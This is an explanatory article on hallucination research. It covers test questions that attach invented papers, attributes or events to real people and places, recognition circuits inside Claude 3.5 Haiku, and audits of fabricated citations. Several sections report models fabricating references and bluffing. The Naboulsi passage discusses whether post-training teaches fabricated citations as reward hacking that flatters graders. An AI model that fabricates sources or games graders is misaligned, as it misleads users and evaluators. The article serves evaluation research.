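# Hybrid probes: testing language models with real entities and invented works or attributes

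## What a hybrid probe is and how it differs from a wholly invented one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. Their answers sometimes include fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to study hallucinations is to ask a model about something that does not exist. This makes scoring fairly simple, because any information the model gives about it can be counted as hallucination by definition, as Jung and Gonen (2026) do in *PHANTOMBENCH*, a benchmark of more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names.

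A hybrid probe is a test question that attaches an invented thing to a real one, such as a nonexistent paper to a real author, a nonexistent riot to a real city, or a nonexistent clause to a real statute. The real entity is the anchor, and the nonexistent element is the invented part. In a wholly invented probe, the entity and everything that identifies it are made up. A model fabricates when it gives details about the invented part as if it were real, and the fabrication rate is the share of answers that do this.

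Four questions with the same wording show the difference. Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in the journal *Mind* in 1950. The author Osbert Tillivane and the title "Counting Machinery and Memory" are invented.

| Question | What is real | What a correct answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| In which journal did Alan Turing publish "Computing Machinery and Intelligence"? | Author and paper | Name *Mind* |
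| In which journal did Alan Turing publish "Counting Machinery and Memory"? | Author only | Accept Turing; reject or doubt the paper |
| In which journal did Osbert Tillivane publish "Counting Machinery and Memory"? | Neither | Decline, or doubt that either exists |
| In which journal did Osbert Tillivane publish "Computing Machinery and Intelligence"? | Paper only | Accept the paper; correct the author |

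A model can handle Tillivane's invented paper with a crude rule, declining whenever the name is unfamiliar. That rule doesn't help with Turing's invented paper, because Turing's name is among the most familiar in computing. Models have an internal signal of familiarity with a name, called recognition, which can be present even when the model lacks the fact asked for. To answer well, the model needs information connecting Turing to the title, either that his writings do not include it or at least that the model has no support for the claim that they do. *Mind* is also a plausible guess, since Turing did publish there and it would be a likely answer if the paper existed.

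The question that credits Tillivane with Turing's real paper is also a hybrid, with the paper as its anchor. The answer "*Mind*" correctly names the paper's journal, so a grader who checked only the journal would pass it, even though the answer doesn't correct the false authorship.

Identical wording matters because a model may respond to the phrasing as much as to the names. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this by taking a real factual question and replacing the one named entity it is about with a fictional entity of the same type, leaving every other word unchanged. Replacing an author's name this way produces a question about an invented person. A hybrid question about a real author instead keeps the name and replaces only the title.

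The ordinary question about the same anchor serves as a matched control. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a real work by a real person. The models gave three different wrong titles, and two also placed the degree at Harvard or MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon. A model that answers an ordinary question wrongly in this way will probably do the same on a hybrid, so its failure there would reveal little about the effect of the invented part.

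Published benchmarks do not always keep hybrid and wholly invented probes apart. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask about a printer from the made-up brand JetPrintIMIO and about a made-up bookstore called Storyhouse in Hong Kong. Both questions belong to the same subtask and count toward the same score, although the bookstore is paired with a real city. Each of the subtask's test sets has 300 businesses and 300 events, generated with real cities or countries, and only 50 product brands. A real city does little to constrain the invented name, though, since a bookstore in Hong Kong could be called almost anything.

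### Four constructions

The simplest hybrid gives a real entity an item it never had. Such hybrids also occur outside deliberate tests. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, includes one that credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 paper on reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2. Neel Nanda is a known researcher in that field, but no paper with that title exists. A borderline case comes from *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that a supplied text cannot answer. One of its "phantom product line" questions is how many Model Z cars were sold, when the text states that the planned Model Z never came out. Such a car has a name, a plan and perhaps press coverage, so a model can say true things about it even though it had no sales.

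Another kind of hybrid probe gives the real entity an invented attribute or event instead of changing the list of items. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, found a natural example among real search queries, "what is the stock symbol for mars candy". Mars is not publicly traded and has no stock symbol. Another of their questions, where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, is a borderline case because someone may sell one. The best answer they could supply was that they could not verify that anyone does.

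A false link joins two real things. Kim and colleagues report that in January 2021 the search engine Bing answered "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with 1896. Curie and uranium are both real, but she didn't discover it. "When did Thomas Edison invent the lightbulb?" would be a poor test of a false link, because other people made electric lamps before Edison and the credit is disputed.

Finally, a name can be assembled from pieces of real names. Jung and Gonen cut existing names into common patterns ("Battle for") and rarer fragments ("Wagner"), recombine them within a category such as historical events, and discard any result that appears in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. This produces names such as "Delta Air train crash". HalluLens does something similar with species names, producing "Penapis lusitanica". Such a name has an anchor only if enough of a real entity survives in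 it. "Delta Air" plainly refers to an airline. "Battle for Wagner" may refer to a real event unintentionally, because Union troops twice assaulted a Fort Wagner in July 1863, and a model that described those assaults might be reading the question sensibly.

### Ways to fail

The obvious failure is fabrication. When asked about the invented paper "Counting Machinery and Memory", the model replies that Turing published it in *Mind* in 1951 and perhaps adds a summary.

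Silent substitution is harder to catch. The model answers about a similar real thing without saying that it has changed the question. Jung and Gonen give the example of a made-up term, "deathinducing excitation", which a model replaces with the real "death-inducing signaling complex" and then explains. The explanation may be entirely true, and they point out that a user is likely to overlook the switch. A grader may be unable to classify a short answer. For example, "*Mind*, 1950" could be a fabricated fact about the invented paper or a correct fact about the real "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". If the model asks whether the user means the real paper, it has not failed.

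The model can also deny that the anchor exists. This would be absurd with Turing, but with a mid-career chemist the denial looks prudent. The same reply would be correct in a wholly invented probe, so only a hybrid or a matched control exposes the error. Bang and colleagues use separate tasks to measure false acceptance of things that do not exist and false refusal of questions that have answers. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on nonexistent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

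Papers differ on what counts as abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, define it broadly to include "I don't know", stated uncertainty, objections to the question and answers to only part of it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) is stricter, giving credit only when a model admits that it does not know, not when it asserts that the thing does not exist. It argues that a model can rarely establish nonexistence from the sources it has, especially for recent items, so a flat denial is an unsupported claim even when it is true.

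That objection is fair for questions about new products, but weaker for hybrid probes whose designers have checked the invented part. Abstention here includes both admitting ignorance and questioning whether the thing exists, though the two are not equally informative. A model that answers "I don't know which journal published it" avoids fabrication but still accepts that there was a paper. Replies that abstain can also contain errors elsewhere. Of 64 that Jung and Gonen inspected by hand, 17.2% included something false or nonexistent.

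### Presupposition

All four Turing questions presuppose that somebody published a paper. In linguistics, a presupposition is information that a speaker marks as given rather than as the point being made. Names and definite descriptions ("the dissent", "Turing's paper") are standard triggers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011). A presupposition survives when the sentence becomes a question. "When was it published?" presupposes that it was published, and answering with a date means accepting that.

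Some of Jung and Gonen's prompts ask whether a thing exists, while others assume it does and ask for its meaning, date or place. Across six models, the rate of non-abstaining answers rose from 16.2% for questions about existence to 33.4% for questions about meaning. This suggests that the models often have enough information to doubt that the thing exists but do not use it when the question assumes that it does. Some of the gap may also arise because a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer than a yes-or-no question does.

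Work on human conversation gives a reason to think that a real anchor makes a presupposition easier to accept, and also a reason to doubt it. When a speaker mentions "Fred's sister", listeners who did not know he had one normally add her to what they take as known. Philosophers call this accommodation. The Stanford article suggests that it goes more smoothly when the new information has "anchors into the common ground", meaning that it can be tied to something already given. An unknown paper by Turing has such an anchor, but an unknown paper by an unknown author such as Tillivane does not.

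The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave an example of the opposite effect. When people are told that the king of France is bald, they tend to feel that the question of truth does not arise, since there is no king. They are readier to call a statement false if it says that the king of France visited a certain real exhibition yesterday. Strawson's explanation was that this second statement is about the exhibition, which exists, so the missing king affects only a detail. By that reasoning, mentioning something real makes it easier for people to reject the invented part. Both observations concern people, so neither is evidence about language models, but the two effects are worth looking for in models because models learn from what people write.

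People seem to want failed presuppositions challenged. Kim and colleagues showed five raters 100 questions with failed presuppositions and several styles of reply. The raters preferred replies that named the unverified assumption to a bare "this question is unanswerable" and to replies that added a related sentence from Wikipedia. The study was small, and the raters worked on an internal Google platform. But failed presuppositions were common in ordinary searches, accounting for 30 of the 100 unanswerable questions the researchers sampled.

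### Closed and open inventories

It is easier to reject the invented part of a hybrid if you know the anchor's inventory, the full list of what it really has. Harper Lee's inventory is closed, meaning short and well documented. She published two novels, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *Go Set a Watchman*, so anyone who knows both titles, and knows that there are only two, can reject a third with some confidence. A chemist with 600 papers has an open inventory. Nobody remembers the whole list, and a plausible title in the right subfield might well be on it, so the honest reply is closer to "I can't confirm that one".

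The distinction comes from database research. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement missing from the database is false, while under the open-world assumption, its truth is unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, illustrate this with a small database that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. Asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The open-world system can't rule out a false citizenship, but the closed-world system would also deny Curie's real Russian and French citizenships, which are missing from the database too. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how such databases are built, gives a more extreme example of the open-world assumption. Even with 500 Bob Dylan songs on file, a system must answer "maybe"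 when asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless the database names another composer.

Rejecting a candidate because it is missing from a list requires knowing both the items on the list and that the list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues define a database as complete for a given query when it returns exactly what an ideal database of all true statements would return. If a database holds 218 winners of the physics Nobel and 218 is the known total, it should reject every further candidate.

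A language model has difficulty telling that a real entity lacks a particular work or attribute, because it learns tendencies from text rather than consulting a complete list, and text seldom records what is absent. Kim and colleagues give the example of the company Mars, since hardly anyone writes down that a company has no stock symbol. For the same reason, no page is likely to state that Turing did not write "Counting Machinery and Memory". A list that seems complete can also grow. *Go Set a Watchman* appeared in 2015, 55 years after Harper Lee's first novel, and a confident claim that she had published only one novel would then have become false.

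The designer of a probe can also have trouble confirming that a name or title doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen call a name nonexistent if it has no exact match in their corpus, but a later web search flagged 4.6% of the names it checked as existing. Removing those names did not change their findings. If a probe is built around a prolific author, a careful designer would check the author's full publication list, since an invented title in a crowded field could match the title of a real conference abstract.

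### Why models guess at all

None of this explains why a model without the relevant knowledge names a journal instead of declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the fullest general account in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their account begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text.

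Pretraining rewards a probable continuation. After "Turing published the paper in", a journal name is probable and a confession of ignorance is not. Kalai and colleagues show that the trouble would persist even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Their argument compares writing valid text with the easier-looking task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

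error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday, the wrong dates outnumber the right one 364 to 1, so the correction terms are minor, and a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must often state false ones. In a simplified setting the bound becomes concrete. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals, which appear over and over, cause little trouble.

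The inequality does not depend on whether the person in the question is real, so it explains why models guess but does not show whether anchors make them guess more.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention in one family of open models, Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Overall, training after the pretrained base improved abstention in most of their scenarios, but not for questions that lack needed context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check as correct, then reduced abstention. Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts.

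Scoring also discourages abstention. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to keep the one that guesses more.

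A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should guess. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the model's chance of being right is *p*, guessing scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

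On a hybrid probe, *p* is zero because no journal published the paper, so a guess cannot earn a point under any of these schemes. But the model must decide whether to guess without being told which kind of question it faces. Nearly all the questions about Turing in its training had answers, and a question about an unfamiliar Turing paper looks much like a hard question that has an answer. With Tillivane, the strange name is at least a clue that the subject may be invented.

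## A real researcher and a paper that person did not write

An unfamiliar name such as Tillivane gives a model a clue that it may have no answer, but a famous name does not. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced this difference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their examples involves a well-known AI researcher and a paper he did not write.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

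A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes the network hard to read. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The graph describes the substitute, so it only suggests what the original model does. To test what it suggested, they turned the features up or down in the original model and checked whether its answer changed.

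They began with an unknown man, Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", the sort of probable guess that pretraining rewards. When asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the chat version, features related to sports still pushed toward naming a sport, but a group of features that the researchers labeled "can't answer" outweighed them. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so it appears to be on by default for any question. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to come on whenever a name appears, add to its activity. The model therefore declines to answer unless something suppresses the group.

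Michael Jordan's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The other two prompts asked for a paper by a named researcher. For Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. For Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a very famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, not Karpathy.

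| Name in the question | Answer | "Known entity" and "known answer" features | "Can't answer" features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan (sport) | Basketball | Active | Inactive or weak |
| Michael Batkin (sport) | Apology, no record found | Too weak to suppress refusal | Active |
| Josh Batson (a paper) | Cannot confidently name one | "Known answer" features inactive | Active |
| Andrej Karpathy (a paper) | The ImageNet paper | Several active, but less than for Jordan | Suppressed |

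The wrong title is a sensible guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the ImageNet paper is a landmark of the field. To explain why the model guessed for Karpathy but declined for Batson, Lindsey and colleagues propose that it recognized Karpathy's name and that this suppressed the refusal, even though the model had not recalled any of his papers.

Interventions in both directions support this. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The same change on the Batson question produced an invented answer, and the effect grew as they turned the features up further. Turning the features down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. On the Karpathy question, turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer.

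Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, although a simple version of the account predicts that it would be. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Tests on four names are enough to show that such a circuit can exist, but not to show how often it causes errors.

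The Karpathy prompt also isn't a hybrid probe, because it asked for a paper without planting a false title. The model itself falsely linked a real person to a real paper. Applying the result to a question such as "In which journal did Turing publish 'Counting Machinery and Memory'?" is an inference: Turing's name would activate the recognition features, these would suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model would name a journal. The inference is more attractive because the "can't answer" features are active both when the assistant lacks information and when it questions the premise of a question, as it should with a hybrid probe. If recognizing Turing suppresses them, it may also suppress the objection to the paper.

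But an invented title might itself trigger a warning. The "unknown name" features responded to the pieces of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. It is unknown whether the model has anything similar for unfamiliar titles, which usually consist of familiar words. A question about one title also gives the model something definite to check, whereas a request for any paper by Karpathy leaves it free to choose.

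### Familiarity with a name and reliability of the answer

Javier Ferrando and colleagues had already reported something similar to the recognition circuit in *Do I Know This Entity?* (ICLR 2025). They used sparse autoencoders, another way of splitting a network's activity into readable features, and found directions that mark entities as known or unknown. According to Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, these directions influence the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity, and pushing a model along the unknown-entity direction makes it refuse. They also carry over from one type of entity to another. This evidence suggests that recognition is a fairly general mechanism that responds to the name rather than the particular fact.

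Brzezinka then measured how far familiarity with a name and correct answers about it diverge. The study covers four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It uses 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 fabricated ones in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). One fabricated name is "Roman Lewandowicz", modelled on the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Each model received 504 one-sentence questions, one about each name.

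The main measurement asks how concentrated a model's activity is just before it answers. If *a*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, that neuron's share is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ², is large when a few neurons account for most of the activity. A second measure, the entropy of the shares, is large when the activity is spread out. Brzezinka scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a random famous name and a random fabricated one in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The better measure scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in every domain and at every size.

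Fabricated names might stand out simply because they are unusual, so the comparison between famous and obscure real names matters more. The signal separated those just as well, at 0.96 to 1.00. It was much worse at separating obscure real athletes from fabricated ones, at 0.70 to 0.82. The signal mostly distinguishes names that are familiar to the model from unfamiliar ones, and it is a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar person exists.

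It also doesn't show whether an answer about a famous person is right. Brzezinka collected five answers about each athlete from each model. When all five had to be correct, the models from smallest to largest got 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes right. That standard was somewhat harsh, because it failed some answers that a length limit had cut off. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Yet even the smallest model's activity separated famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly.

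The typical error was to identify the athlete correctly but add an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. Hybrid probes deliberately pair a real person with an invented attribute, but here the models produced that pairing in response to an ordinary question. Among the famous athletes, neither measure of concentration reliably separated correct answers from false ones. A score based on how much five answers to the same question disagreed in meaning worked better, separating correct from incorrect answers at 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models across all the athletes.

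The Bielik models almost never acted on the familiarity signal. Their 2,520 answers about athletes included two refusals and one hedge, although two-thirds of the names were obscure or fabricated. The prompt required a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but that can't be the whole explanation. Google's Gemma-4-12B was given the same prompts and refused all five times for 24 of the 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure real ones and 7 of the famous ones.

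Gemma refused slightly more questions about obscure real athletes than about fabricated ones, so its refusals follow familiarity rather than existence. This resembles the crude rule that works for Tillivane but not for Turing, so we can infer little from it about how Gemma would answer a question about an award that Lewandowski never received. Brzezinka did not include such questions. The evidence on behavior covers only athletes, and Claude models did all the judging.

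Recognition is also hard to predict from a researcher's reputation. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. An answer counted only if it gave a specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed from the question. On average, 40% of the models recognized a working researcher, while 92% recognized a named machine-learning method. Only about 10% recognized an engineer from the long author list of the DeepSeek-V3 report, even though the model it describes is famous. Citation counts and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition. Anyone building hybrid probes around "famous" and "obscure" researchers should therefore test whether a model recognizes each name rather than rely on citation counts.

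Among Li and Shi's invented controls, people and tools scored 0.02 or less, but papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title allows plausible guesses about the contents. A model that has never seen "Counting Machinery and Memory" can still write a paragraph about early computers and storage that sounds like its abstract. Attributing the invented paper to a real author gives the model more material for the fabrication.

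### References that models invent

Hybrid questions about papers also arise unintentionally, as when a chatbot supplies a reference with a real author and a false title and the user then asks what the paper found. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder checked 636 references from short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Naser (2026) recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that the fabricated references often joined real author names to fictitious titles.

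Some of these references end up in print. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of conference papers on language processing, lists a reference that credits Yejin Choi, Maarten Sap and other established researchers with a 2023 paper called "Do large language models understand instructions?". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* sorts 100 fabricated citations into types. They came from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1% of all accepted papers, and each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers. The company GPTZero found the citations with an automated tool and then had people check them.

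The taxonomy classes 66 of the 100 citations as total fabrication, meaning they have no overlap with any real work. Another 27 are "partial attribute corruption", a mixture of real and false details. One of these names nine power-systems researchers who did publish together in 2020, but gives their paper the wrong title, volume and page range. Of the other seven, four have a working link to an unrelated paper, two contain unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one is classed as a plausible invented title.

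The 27 include real titles with false authors and real papers with the wrong venue or year, so the figure is not a count of real authors with false titles. The "Nanda, N." citation is instead the one classed as a plausible invented title. One person coded every citation by whichever defect seemed most prominent, so some real names may also be among the total fabrications.

Naser's audit seems to point the other way. Naser automatically checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three scholarly databases, and 29,028 missed the threshold for confirmation. Of those, only 6.0% resembled no indexed work. Another 4.7% were "distant chimeras", loosely based on something real, and 31% were near misses, which Naser interprets as corrupted versions of real titles. The remaining 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold.

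The two studies count different things. People had already checked the NeurIPS citations and judged them probably fabricated, while Naser's unconfirmed group includes many real papers. In a separate check of 75 citations from just below the threshold, 71 were genuine. The 6.0% is therefore a share of everything the databases failed to confirm, and the share among true fabrications must be higher.

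Naser's scoring rule also makes it hard to count real authors with false titles. It compares a citation with a database record and computes

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

A score of 80 or more confirms the citation. Suppose a model cites a real author and the year of one of that author's papers, but invents a title that shares no words with the real one. The citation can score at most 40 against that record, which makes it a distant chimera. If the titles share a fifth of their words, the score rises to 52 and the citation becomes a near miss. If the year is wrong and the titles share no words, the score drops to 20 and the citation counts as an outright fabrication. A citation with a real author and a false title can therefore fall into any of these groups.

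The rule can also accept a false author. If a model cites the ImageNet paper with the correct year but names only Karpathy as its author, the title contributes 60 points and the year 20, for a total of 80, which is enough for the rule to confirm the citation. An audit based mainly on titles could miss the error that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

Newer models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026 contained a fabricated reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all, 10.2%, but it declined half the prompts, and 21.3% of the references it supplied were fabricated. References with a real title and a working identifier but an error elsewhere usually listed the correct first author followed by invented coauthors. A user who recognized the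 first author could easily miss the error.

Fabricated references can also get back into training data. One of the NeurIPS citations, to a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, also appears in the first version of a genuine 2024 paper, whose authors later corrected it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* suggests that a model may have learned the false reference from there instead of inventing it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility matters when reusing hybrid probes. Once an invented title has circulated under a real author's name, a model may have been trained on that pairing, so a wrong answer no longer shows that the model made it up.

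### Post-training and requests for citations

Recognition may explain why a model attempts an answer about Karpathy, but not why it has learned to give references it can't support. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether this behavior comes from post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An answer with references looks well supported to a grader who doesn't check them, so training on such grades might teach a model to fabricate references. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model.

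The main experiment used twelve versions of open models, one from each of four training stages in three model families. Each version answered 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

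For the rarely cited works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the end. Most of the increase came in the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Part of the increase occurred because the models cited works more often. For one model, OLMo 2, only 5.3% of answers contained a citation before post-training, compared with 76% at the end, so the low starting rate doesn't show that models are careful about citations before post-training.

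Naboulsi had predicted, more specifically, that fabrication would rise most steeply for rarely cited works, where a model is unlikely to remember the right reference. The results did not show this. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by a further 1.09 for rarely cited works compared with well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. After Naboulsi added three more models, that chance rose to 83% and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. This comparison was a good test of whether models fabricate most readily when a real answer exists but they can't quite recall it.

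The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. In models without post-training, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because those models mostly stopped citing. The difference between the two changes is 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 with the three extra models. The rise in post-trained models held up generally, but the fall in the others did not. In one of the added models, the version of Qwen2.5-72B without post-training, the rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

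A longer answer has more room for false citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of those answers, about 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations. The gap was about 13 points in the originally registered analysis, which did not correct for false citations that the automatic check had accepted as real, so its size depends on how well the checking works.

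In Naser's audit, when the prompts did not ask for references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Wording can also help. In Naboulsi's experiment, a line saying that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers that cited anything from 68% to 32%.

Naboulsi showed that a simple grader could reward this behavior, though none of the evidence proves reward hacking. A model trained to judge answers only by the surface features of their citations preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs. This preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the model was rewarding quantity rather than convincing detail. Another explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that supplies sources on request without being able to check them will fabricate some. Separating the two explanations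 would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

Another language model made most of the decisions about which citations were false. In a check against one person's labels, about 80% of its "fabricated" verdicts were correct, so the exact rates are less reliable than the differences between conditions. Naboulsi's rule on authorship is stricter than Naser's, though, because a real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated.

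A smaller experiment in the same study is directly relevant to recognition. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it processed the text of its own citations. On new questions, the classifier scored 0.886 at separating real citations from fabricated ones, on the same scale as Brzezinka's score. A classifier trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434 on the citations, no better than chance. So at least one model's activity carries information about a whole reference, beyond whether the author's name is familiar. But the model had written those references itself, and it is unknown whether similar information is available when it reads a false title in a user's question.

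### Asking about a planted title

No published experiment appears to have put an invented title under a real author's name, asked models about it and reported how often they fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, describes three kinds of false title that can appear alongside otherwise plausible details. A false title can replace a technical term in a real title with a related one, paraphrase a real title, or be new but typical of its field. Each would make a different kind of hybrid probe, and the first two would also invite silent substitution because they closely resemble the title of a real paper.

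The nearest early test worked in the opposite direction, from title to author. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), researchers had models generate titles and then repeatedly asked who wrote them, expecting the names to vary if a title was invented. For the nonexistent "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of three queries produced John W. Tukey, because the invented title contained the title of his classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

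That example also shows a limit of checking citations by repetition. Naser found that a citation appearing in at least two of three runs matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a citation appearing once. Repetition helps identify random guesses, but it is less useful when one famous name is the obvious guess every time, as Tukey was.

An experiment on research questions suggests that how well real parts fit together matters more than the fact that they are real. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) combines real technical terms into questions that nobody has studied. It classes each combination as nonsense, far-fetched or plausible by how often the terms appear together in published papers. The share of answers implying that someone had already studied the question was 1% for nonsense, 7% for far-fetched combinations and 19% for plausible ones. Every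 question contained real terms, so their presence can't explain the increase. By analogy, a model should be more likely to accept a false title in Karpathy's own field than one about medieval law, though the experiment involved neither authors nor titles.

A direct test would attribute the same invented title to Karpathy and to Batson, after checking that the model recognizes only Karpathy's name. If recognition suppresses refusal, as the circuit suggests, the model should fabricate more when the title is attributed to Karpathy. But the model has also been trained on far more text about Karpathy's real work, which might help it detect that the title isn't his. Naser's figures give some support to this second possibility. The models' citations failed the check least often in AI and language processing (26.6%) and most often in structural engineering (50.1%), where much of the literature requires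 a subscription and probably appears less often in training data.

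## Invented events named with real places and organisations

Researchers have tested invented events on a much larger scale than invented titles. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 names by machine from pieces of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, mostly medical, and 25,510 are "entities", mainly events such as festivals, elections, accidents and strikes. Jung and Gonen tested six open models on every name and another 17 models on smaller sets.

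### How the names are made

The program that recombines pieces of real names separates common patterns from specific words by counting how often each short word sequence occurs among names of one kind, such as accidents. In the invented name "Delta Air train crash", the pattern is evidently "train crash" and the specific words are "Delta Air".

It searches for each new name in Dolma, a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and discards names that appear even once in any of four capitalization styles. The search removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates, and a limit of 20 uses per pattern reduced the rest to 62,411.

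The search finds only exact wording, so a real event can pass as invented if the corpus describes it differently. "Delta Air train crash" would pass even if a train had once hit a Delta fuel truck, as long as newspapers had called the accident something else. To see how much this matters, Jung and Gonen had a model suggest variant wordings for 2,260 of the names. At least one variant appeared in the corpus for 6.9% of them, but excluding those names changed each fabrication rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

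Many of the names fall between hybrid and wholly invented. "Delta Air train crash" includes a real airline, but the program combined the words without regard to what an airline does. Airlines don't run trains, so a model has reason to doubt the event from its name alone, which would not be true of a well-designed hybrid probe about a Delta accident.

"Dock Hill miners' strike" sounds like a real strike, but Dock Hill isn't a well-known place. A model could take the name for an obscure dispute in an obscure town, as it might with a wholly invented name. Other names are oddly phrased but include a recognisable place, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", which contains the name of a real Syrian city.

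Jung and Gonen do not record which names still refer to something real, so their results can't be split into separate rates for hybrid and wholly invented names. Two people rated a sample of names on a five-point scale from generic phrase to specific proper name. The invented entities averaged 2.64, compared with 3.62 for rare real ones, so some of the invented entities may be easier to doubt than a carefully written hybrid.

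### Changing the question and keeping the name

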